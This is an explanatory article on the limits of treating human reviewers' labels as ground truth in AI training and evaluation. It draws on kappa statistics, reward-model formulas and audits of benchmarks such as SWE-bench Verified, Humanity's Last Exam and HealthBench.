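# When should human review labels stop being treated as ground truth?

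## What does it mean to treat a reviewer's label as ground truth?

AI developers ask people to judge their systems' outputs. A reviewer (also called an annotator, rater or grader) might mark an answer "correct" or "harmful", or pick the better of two answers. Each recorded judgment is a label. Developers use labels to train models, to score them, and to check automated judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs in place of a reviewer.

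Treating a label as ground truth means counting a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label. This is convenient, and for a lot of material it does no harm. But a label only records what someone concluded from the material and instructions they had, and people make mistakes. It therefore helps to have a separate term, "reference label", for the label a pipeline uses as ground truth, whether or not it is correct. Engineers often call this a "gold label".

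### Where the terms come from

Machine learning took both "ground truth" and "gold standard" from other fields. The oldest use of "ground truth" in the Oxford English Dictionary is in a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the later measuring sense to American military reconnaissance. Documents in the CIA's online archive use it from January 1964, and a footnote in one explains it as finding out what the land surface is really like, to help the people who operate sensors from aircraft. An aircraft carried a sensor over a site, people on the ground recorded what was there, and analysts compared their records with the sensor data. By November 1967 the practice was routine enough for a working session at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session*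 (1967) describes crews measuring soil moisture and surface temperature during overflights so that analysts could calibrate the aerial infrared images.

Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term "ground truth" had "fallen into disfavor", partly because collection errors had sometimes made the ground data false. Hoffer preferred "surface observations".

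Woodhouse also argues that an accurate ground measurement can measure the wrong thing. Weather stations on the Greenland ice measure albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, over a patch of at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. A comparison by drone showed that the stations overestimated the albedo of the whole pixel by up to 10%. The instruments worked well, but their patch was not typical of the pixel. Researchers who took the station's reading as the truth had been blaming the satellite for the gap. A similar problem arises when a reviewer judges only the first paragraph of an answer and the model's score covers all of it. Woodhouse concludes that "ground truth" is a colloquial name for an "accepted reference value", except for yes-or-no questions such as whether a field grows wheat, where a close look from the ground can be called ground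 truth.

"Gold standard" began as a term for a currency with a fixed value in gold. According to *The history and fate of the gold standard* (2015), an essay in The Lancet, the phrase first appeared in that journal as a mark of quality in a 1975 review of diagnostic criteria for liver disease. The essay's earliest example for randomised trials is a 1982 article that called such a trial an "unattainable" gold standard.

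Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, complained that medical scientists misunderstood the phrase and were thinking of Olympic medals. In medicine, the gold standard is the best test researchers have, so they compare new tests against it. Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020), in *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, quote Claassen's contrast between "the best tool available at the present time" and unattainable perfection. When a better test arrives, it becomes the gold standard. On this reading, a gold label is the best label anyone has so far.

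### One label, four uses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day, and a reviewer marks the chatbot's answer "safe". That label can gain authority in four places.

One of them is the training of a reward model, a model that learns to predict reviewers' preferences. Its material usually consists of pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a mark beside the better answer. The painkiller label enters if a reviewer has marked some other answer to the same question "unsafe", since the developer can then record the safe answer as the winner. The reward model gives every answer a score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

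P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, and nobody needs to look at the original labels again.

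The Bradley-Terry formula allows the worse answer to win sometimes, but it assumes that such upsets are random and become rarer as the gap in quality widens. If reviewers regularly prefer a confident tone to a correct dose, the reward model learns that preference as if it were quality. Isolated errors matter too. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. The push is about 0.05 if the model scores the recorded winner three points above the loser, and about 0.95 if it scores the winner three points below. So when the model correctly scores the better answer three points higher, a wrong label pushes about twenty times as hard as a correct one.

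The label can also become part of a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference labels. A model that calls the painkiller answer "unsafe" then loses a point. This scoring assumes that the labels are right or that their errors cancel out over many items, but the errors usually don't cancel out. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, simulated a classifier of satellite images that was right 85% of the time in each class, and scored it against reference data with small errors. When those errors fell on the same items as the classifier's own, its apparent detection rate, the share of true cases it seemed to find, rose to nearly 89%. When the errors were independent, the classifier looked worse than it was, and its apparent detection rate for a very rare class dropped as low as 15%.

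The same arithmetic applies to safety review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and reviewers correctly label 95% of the safe outputs and 95% of the unsafe ones. They correctly flag 95 outputs and wrongly flag 495. A model that catches 85% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, with errors independent of the reviewers', will match about 155 of their 590 flags. Its apparent detection rate is therefore 26%, and most of its apparent misses are safe outputs that the reviewers wrongly flagged. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that researchers have found wrong labels in public medical image datasets. Gitau treats 94% accuracy against expert labels as a real finding about agreement with those labels, but notes that agreement with clinical reality may differ.

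A third use is to check an automated judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 model outputs by hand for faithfulness to the source text, without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. They rewrote the judge's prompt until its verdicts matched their labels more closely, then compared five judge set-ups on those outputs and on 108 held-out ones. Other checks are much smaller. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 50 items and agreed with the judge on 39.

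Hiding the judge's scores keeps the reviewer from copying the judge, and held-back items show whether the new prompt works on items that weren't used to tune it, but neither precaution checks whether the reviewer is right. If the "safe" label on the painkiller answer is a mistake, a judge that flags the wrong dose loses a point, and a developer who tunes the prompt to fit the labels may remove the judge's ability to catch such errors, which is what it was there to do. The judge then grades thousands of outputs that no person reads.

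Finally, the label can decide a case. A user reports the painkiller answer, a moderator marks it "safe", and the report is closed. This use of the label assumes that the moderator had the authority to decide, and the decision holds even if the moderator was wrong about the dose. It becomes risky if the company later exports its closed reports as training data, because the decision then becomes a reference label that nobody has checked.

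### Three kinds of question

Whether "safe" was the wrong label depends on what the reviewer was being asked, and the word covers several things at once.

Part of it is a question of fact. The dose in the answer either agrees with medical guidance or it doesn't, just as code either meets its specification or doesn't. A label on a question of fact is wrong when it differs from the facts, whatever the reviewer's rank. If ten reviewers approve broken code, all ten labels are wrong. Woodhouse's wheat field is a question of this kind, although checking a proof or a long program takes far more work than visiting a farm.

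The reviewer also has to apply a written rule. Suppose the company's policy permits general information about doses and forbids "detailed medical advice". A reviewer can have every fact right and still give a wrong label by overlooking a clause or applying an outdated version of the policy. To check the label, someone has to compare the case with the rule, and perhaps with earlier decisions. Sometimes that won't be enough, because the rule itself is unclear. If nobody has defined "detailed", nobody can show that a reviewer was wrong to pass a borderline answer, and the company needs to decide what the rule means. Woodhouse describes the same problem in maps that separate forest from woodland, where the mapmaker has to draw an arbitrary line across something continuous.

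The rest is preference or value. Two answers may both give the right dose and comply with the policy, but one may be short and the other full of warnings. A reviewer who picks the short one is reporting a preference. The label is wrong only if it misreports that preference, for example because the reviewer clicked on the wrong side or stopped reading halfway. It isn't wrong just because most people prefer the other answer. But developers usually want to know what users prefer, which is a question of fact about a population, and a sincere label can mislead them if the reviewers' tastes differ from the users'.

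Confusing these kinds of question does measurable harm. Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same objects differently when the question is factual than when it is normative, meaning about whether something breaks a norm. To enforce a dress code, for example, a developer can ask reviewers to describe a garment's features and then work out from the description whether the code forbids it, or can ask them directly whether it breaks the code. Models trained on the descriptions find more violations than models trained on the direct judgments, as Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* reports. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the choice of question can affect a model's performance more than the size of the dataset does. Even if every descriptive label were accurate,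 the dataset would be a poor reference for judgments about violations.

### Being right and having the right to decide

Label accuracy is the share of a reviewer's labels that match the right answer, where one exists. The right to decide comes from the reviewer's role. A moderator who is right 80% of the time still has the authority to close a report, which a model does not gain by being right 95% of the time.

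Gitau cites the World Health Organization's position that in medicine "the final decision should remain with humans", and ties it to clinicians' independent judgment and to accountability. Neither reason depends on the clinician being more accurate than the system, so a clinician's authority to make the final decision is little evidence that the decision is accurate. If a clinician overrules a model's diagnosis, the clinician's diagnosis goes into the patient's record and guides the treatment. A researcher who later scores the model against that record still has to determine which diagnosis was correct.

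How closely a label's accuracy is tied to the reviewer's authority depends on the kind of question. The two nearly coincide for a personal preference, because the reviewer is both entitled to say what they prefer and the best available source on it. Authority has no bearing on accuracy for questions of fact, so a policy team cannot change the safe dose of a drug. But an authorised decision can partly determine the right answer to a question about rules. If the team decides that a daily maximum does not count as "detailed medical advice", the policy has that meaning from then on, and earlier labels may need another look.

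### Agreement, accuracy and kappa

Developers often lack an independent right answer, so they instead report how often reviewers give the same label. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes this agreement between raters, often called "reliability", from agreement with a gold standard, which is "validity". Two reviewers can have excellent reliability and still be wrong if they share a misconception.

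Raw agreement also flatters reviewers when one label is much more common than the other. Imagine two reviewers who each flag 5% of outputs as unsafe and who give the same label to 92% of all items. Out of 1,000 outputs, their labels must fall like this:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| First reviewer passes | 40 | 910 | 950 |
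| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Now suppose that each had flagged 5% at random, without reading anything. Both would flag an item with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. They would agree on 90.5% of items by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, Po, goes beyond this chance agreement, Pe, as a share of the distance it could have gone:

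κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows why a kappa of 0.16 is reason for concern here. Each reviewer flagged 50 outputs, but only 10 outputs were flagged by both. If each reviewer had flagged half of all items, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. The small check of a judge on 50 items had only 78% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.63, because its labels were spread more evenly over three categories.

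*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes two objections that critics raise to kappa. First, its chance correction assumes that reviewers are always guessing, which is unrealistic. Second, when two experts pass most items because they correctly see that most are fine, their kappa score doesn't reflect that. Kappa therefore tends to understate agreement on rare categories, and unsafe outputs are usually rare. The four counts in the table are more informative than either summary figure, and publishing them takes no extra work.

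Even a high kappa doesn't show that reviewers' labels are correct. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, three senior physicians diagnosed each case independently, and a wider panel settled their differences to produce the gold standard for grading the models. The physicians' kappa was 0.82 (Fleiss's version, which handles more than two reviewers), and the study presented this as confirmation that the standard was reliable and stable. The standard was reliable, but all three physicians had worked from the same records, so anything misleading in a record could have misled them all.

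For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 chatbot responses to check an automated judge, and a second expert labelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the first expert's labels. On one code, kappa was only 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The researchers suggest that the distinction behind this code is hard to apply, which seems right. The experts' disagreement also means that some of the judge's labels would have been marked differently if the second expert's labels had been the reference, and the two kappas can't show which expert was the better choice.

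Agreement does set an upper limit on accuracy. If every output in the table really is either safe or unsafe, then one reviewer must be wrong on each of the 80 items where they differ, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 96%. Reviewers at that limit could still be making very different errors. If only the 10 outputs that both flagged are unsafe, each reviewer has 40 false alarms and passes nothing unsafe. If all 90 outputs that either of them flagged are unsafe, each reviewer is still 96% accurate but passes 40 of the 90, a false approval rate of 44%. There may also be unsafe outputs among the 910 that both reviewers passed, which the table would show only as agreement.

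## How often are labels wrong when a right answer exists?

Errors that all the reviewers share can be found only by checking the labels again, with more time or better evidence than the first reviewers had. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), Curtis Northcutt and colleagues rechecked widely used test sets in 2021 and found that label errors were pervasive and could change the ranking of models. More recent audits cover programming problems and specialist science questions, where checking a single label can take an expert hours.

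### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a report and edits the project's code, and an automatic grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote. If every test passes, the edit counts as correct. The tests act as the reference label, although the developers wrote them only to check their own fix.

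OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to find out which SWE-bench problems were fair (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each developer first had to pass a trial on problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, grading from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a problem if even one reviewer reported a serious flaw, knowing that this rule would throw out some good problems. The rule removed 68.3% of the 1,699 problems, and 500 of the remaining problems became SWE-bench Verified.

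This was a cautious review, and a good many flawed problems got through it anyway. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked every flaw they reported. They judged 59.4% of the 138 to be flawed, which is 82 problems:

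- In 35.5% of the audited problems the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of implementation that a correct solution need not share.
- In 18.8% the tests were too wide, and checked for behaviour that the description never asked for.
- The other 5.1% had assorted flaws.

One example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to change how pylint draws diagrams of a program so that they show the types a programmer has declared. The project's developers solved this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A model that writes a good solution but gives the function another name fails at the import, before the tests have checked anything.

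The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because a model kept failing them, which is more likely to happen with flawed problems, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would be 16.4% of the 500. At least about 16% of SWE-bench Verified is therefore flawed, provided that the engineers' verdicts were right.

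Three reviewers had checked each of the 82 problems, and none had reported a serious flaw. Even if every problem OpenAI removed in 2024 really was flawed, each reviewer, working independently, would have had to miss about two flaws in five for so many others to get past all three. Or the reviewers missed fewer flaws but tended to miss the same ones. That is easy to believe, because a flaw like the name of an imported function is hard to recognize until a working solution fails because of it.

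An audit that starts from failures can find tests that reject good work, but it will rarely find tests that accept bad work. To find those, *UTBoost* (2025) added test cases and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches (proposed code changes) that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes, and correcting the scores changed 11 of the 45 places on the benchmark's leaderboard. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches, then built tests to catch them. They strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems. The new tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems, and the leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. These results call for some caution, because generated tests can also be too narrow and reject good patches.

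### The successor, SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's February audit recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from that benchmark, done with Anthropic's model Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature that the problem asked for. Worse, one problem's tests reject a correct solution. The project's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and had written tests to match. They later fixed both, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests.

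OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each problem and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each problem, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall rate at about 30%.

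The gap between 200 and 249 gives some idea of how much an error rate depends on who checks the labels. Lenient tests account for part of the gap. The engineers chose them as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had let through.

### Ordinary yes-or-no labels

Test suites are an unusual kind of label. More familiar labels record a person's answer to a question about something they read. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) rechecked four datasets of this kind: MNBM (summaries), BEGIN (dialogue), VitaminC (claims to verify) and PAWS (paraphrases). In each dataset, a reviewer had recorded whether a second text was consistent with a source text.

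The researchers drew 160 items from each dataset and gave them to four language models, using four differently worded prompts. They averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to "consistent" and "inconsistent", and took the more likely answer as the models' combined prediction. When that prediction differed from the recorded label, two experts relabelled the item without seeing the old label or the prediction, then discussed any disagreements.

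| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column accounts for sampling error in a sample of 160. Some of the errors are hard to explain except by haste. In BEGIN, a reviewer marked the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a source text that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

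Disagreement with the models was not, by itself, good evidence that a label was wrong. The percentages work out to 182 disputed labels among the 640. The experts overturned 84 of these, so the original reviewers were right in slightly more than half of the disputes. But when the models were confident, giving more than 95% probability to the answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

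The experts' verdicts were also open to question. Both experts helped write the study, and they agreed on only 76% of the items they rechecked before discussing them, and 93% afterward. The 21% error rate therefore includes some items on which an expert had at first sided with the original reviewer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Expert knowledge does not remove the problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from specialists. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*, they accepted a question only if leading models failed it. They also did not expect a reviewer to verify a full solution if that would take more than about five minutes, which is very little for questions at this level. (Experts who check long research reports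 face the same difficulty.)

Selecting questions that models fail also selects for wrong answer keys. If 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models correctly answer 80% of the rest, the filter leaves 19 sound questions out of every 100 submitted. It removes almost none of the 5 with a wrong key, because correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. About 5 of the remaining 24 questions, or 21%, then have a wrong key. These figures are invented, but any benchmark that keeps only the questions models get wrong will concentrate its errors in this way.

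In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, reported that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading when compared with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis to reach that figure, and it released a smaller set of questions that passed. Phan and colleagues then ran their own review, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed. They also started a version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, that they can keep correcting.

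A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, and the gap between 15% and 29% comes partly from different counting rules. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to resolve the disputes by checking each question. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, several models each attempted the question eight times, and an internal panel reviewed the results. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. Another 1,143 looked repairable and were revised, with two independent teams proposing corrections and experts choosing the final version. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the researchers lacked the expertise or the evidence to decide.

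The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam was wrong, because many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the items whose question or answer had changed, and 10 points on the whole test. If only the changed items moved its score, they must make up about 26% of the test, and most of the other models' gains imply a similar share. The researchers therefore thought that roughly a quarter of the items needed a different question or answer, including items with misprinted formulas as well as those with false answers.

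One correction concerns speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The exam question was what fraction of the drafted pieces the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the rule for accepting a piece compares two probabilities that are identical by assumption. The specialist who wrote the question had applied a true fact about hardware to a question about an algorithm. A reviewer with five minutes could easily have approved the original answer.

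### Errors that an audit of disagreements cannot find

Most of these audits used models to choose which labels experts would recheck. This saves a great deal of expert time, but the resulting rates in the table leave out any item that the models and the original reviewer got wrong in the same way. Nahum and colleagues, for example, sent an item to the experts only if the models' answers differed from its label, and otherwise kept the label as correct.

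The same procedure also biases the scores in the models' favor. Each item has only two possible answers, so overturning a label means adopting the models' joint verdict, and the corrections could only raise that verdict's score. GPT-4, one of the four models behind the verdict, went from 73% accuracy to 83% and from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the datasets' original labels, dropped from second place to eighth out of nine, perhaps because it had learned the reviewers' mistakes. GPT-4's improvement is probably real, since the experts judged blind, but checking the items where the models' verdict matched the label could only have reduced it.

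An audit limited to suspicious items can leave many doubtful labels in place, so it helps to check some items at random too. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) compares the two approaches on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which reviewers marked the better one. The researchers' method flagged suspicious pairs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each label was wrong. It faulted 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of pairs chosen at random. The difference between these rates is more reliable than the rates themselves, because which answer is "better" is partly a matter of taste and the AI judges varied in strictness. Of 191 errors that Gemini confirmed, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38.

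Even a very good filter leaves a surprising number of errors behind. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark items and looked for items that stronger models got "wrong" more often than weaker ones. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here P(match) is the probability that a model gives the answer in the key, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of matching the key is c for a very weak model and d for an extremely strong one. On a sound item, d should be close to 1, however hard the item is. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, so a curve with d = 0 fits the answers better than one with d = 1. Land and Bikel flagged the 874 items where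 the d = 0 curve fit better.

A separate model that combined the opinions of several others judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the unflagged ones. One flagged item asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer in its key said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. About 18,300 items were unflagged, so 3% is about 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged. Over 40% of the items the model judged mislabelled or subjective had therefore not been flagged. The model may well share errors with the 114 models whose answers produced the flags.

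Models tend to share errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. On 134 questions, all the usable answers from the models agreed with each other and contradicted the label. The researchers called these labels only "candidates" for correction, because agreement among three models that tend to make the same mistakes is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

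### What label errors do to a score

For yes-or-no questions the effect on a score is simple to work out, if the label's errors are independent of the model's. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. The model matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and that happens with probability (1 − a)e. So

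measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. A model that guesses scores 50%, as it would with perfect labels. Label errors therefore lower the scores of the best models most, and when a very accurate model's answer differs from the label, the label is quite likely to be wrong. Label errors also multiply every real difference in accuracy by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so a 5-point gap between two models shows up as 4 points.

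Anyone who knows e can run the formula backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 10% of labels are wrong, a score of 86% implies a true accuracy a of 0.76 / 0.8 = 95%. But this estimate is sensitive to the label error rate e, and if e is really 8%, the same score implies a true accuracy of just under 93%. With more than two possible answers, a wrong model answer and a wrong label will often differ, so the second term, (1 − a)e, shrinks. With open-ended questions it nearly vanishes, and measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e).

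SWE-bench Verified fits this last case fairly well. If its tests reject every correct solution to 16.4% of the problems, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. That ceiling would help explain why the best published result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. The lenient tests raise scores, but they don't correct the error, because they give points to whichever systems happen to produce the wrong patches those tests accept.

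The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, but they may not be. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that a model is wrong on 5% of the questions, always by making the same mistake as the reviewers. It matches the 90% of labels that are correct and another 5% that are wrong, so it scores 95%. A perfect model still scores 90%, so a developer who chose between the two by score would choose the less accurate model.

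A model can also match wrong labels because it has seen them before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's engineers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one problem needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the Django project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model that ranked high on a public leaderboard, agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. They could not tell whether it had trained on the benchmark's items or on data that developers had shaped to resemble them.

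## What does disagreement between reviewers show?

Many items have no established answer that an auditor can check the label against. Often the first sign of a problem with a label is that two reviewers have labelled the same item differently. One of them may have been careless, but they may also have understood the instructions differently, lacked a fact that would have settled the question, or held different values. These problems need different remedies, so a developer who treats every disagreement as noise will often choose the wrong one.

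### Four sources of disagreement

A slip is a label that the reviewer would take back on a second look. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who checks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" twice and marks it true once and false once. Tiredness and distraction cause slips, so shorter sessions help. Extra reviewers also help, because the others will usually outvote a rare, independent mistake. To detect slips, a developer has to give the same reviewer the same item again some time later, with the old label hidden. Few datasets include such repeats.

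Reviewers sometimes disagree because the item or the instruction is unclear. In the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage, so two careful reviewers may read it differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to show what the writer meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Rewriting the item or defining the concept reduces this kind of disagreement, while adding reviewers only gives a more precise estimate of how many people read the text each way.

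Reviewers may also disagree because they lack information, even when they understand the item. Two clinicians judging whether a dose of painkiller is safe may have different patients in mind, one a healthy adult and the other someone with liver disease. Adding the patient's details would probably resolve the disagreement. Reviewers can also lack background knowledge. In another example from Chew and colleagues, a reviewer with medical training knows that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, while a reviewer without that training marks the claim false every time. Resolving that disagreement takes a better-informed reviewer or a source to consult.

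Finally, reviewers can differ in their values or interpretations. One may find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another doesn't, and each will give the same answer as before if asked again. Clearer instructions may get them to agree about what a policy forbids, but they will still differ about what offends them.

### Physicians' disputes in HealthBench

Medical judgments give some idea of how much these sources matter in practice. To check the grading in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health answers, physicians read a conversation and a model's reply, then marked whether the reply met a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments. They came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one reply and one criterion.

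The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36.

In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on tags that recorded what kind of uncertainty a conversation contained. Borgohain and Mariathas used the tags to compare 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed |
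|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

When a case had missing context or ambiguous wording, the odds of a dispute (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) were 2.55 times as high as when it had no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Presumably physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and that a good reply makes this clear.

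This evidence is observational, and the conversations with missing context may have had criteria that were harder to apply. But a second set of tags shows the same pattern. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% of cases where it gave enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that much of the disagreement is structural, and they are cautious about how much better information could achieve, because the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disputes. But that figure could be low even if the tags captured everything relevant, because when only two physicians grade a case, whether they split is largely chance. If every case with missing context or ambiguous wording had a 28% chance of a dispute and every other case had a 13% chance, the tags would still explain only about 3% of the variation. A more useful measure is how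 many disputes better information might prevent. If the 28.0% in the table fell to 13.2%, about 31% of all the disputes in those 8,526 cases would disappear.

### What the 81.8% residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the sources of variation in the labels themselves. They scored each label as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and modelled it as

label = average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

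Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy the criteria are to meet accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8%, the residual, as noise made up of slips and physicians' differing reactions to particular cases.

The physician share suggests that replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would do very little to reduce disputes. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disputes fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

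Their reading of the residual goes too far. The model has no term for the quality of a particular reply, so the residual also contains real differences between cases. If two physicians both mark a bad reply "not met", they agree, but both labels are far from the average for that criterion and add to the residual.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If a share p of physicians would mark a case "met", the labels for that case have a variance of p(1 − p), and two physicians chosen at random will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within cases is therefore half the rate at which pairs of physicians differ. That rate is about 22%, so the variance within cases is about 0.11. The total variance of the labels is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind makes up about 61% of it. Differences in strictness account for 2.4% of the total, which leaves a little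 under 60% for slips and differing reactions to particular cases. Another 23% or so of the total comes from differences between cases that the physicians saw in the same way.

Even the corrected figure can't show which source of disagreement dominates. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly every dispute is a tie. A tie doesn't necessarily mean that physicians in general are evenly divided. If nine in ten would mark a case "met", two chosen at random will still disagree 18% of the time. A third and fourth opinion would help distinguish a lone dissenter from a real division.

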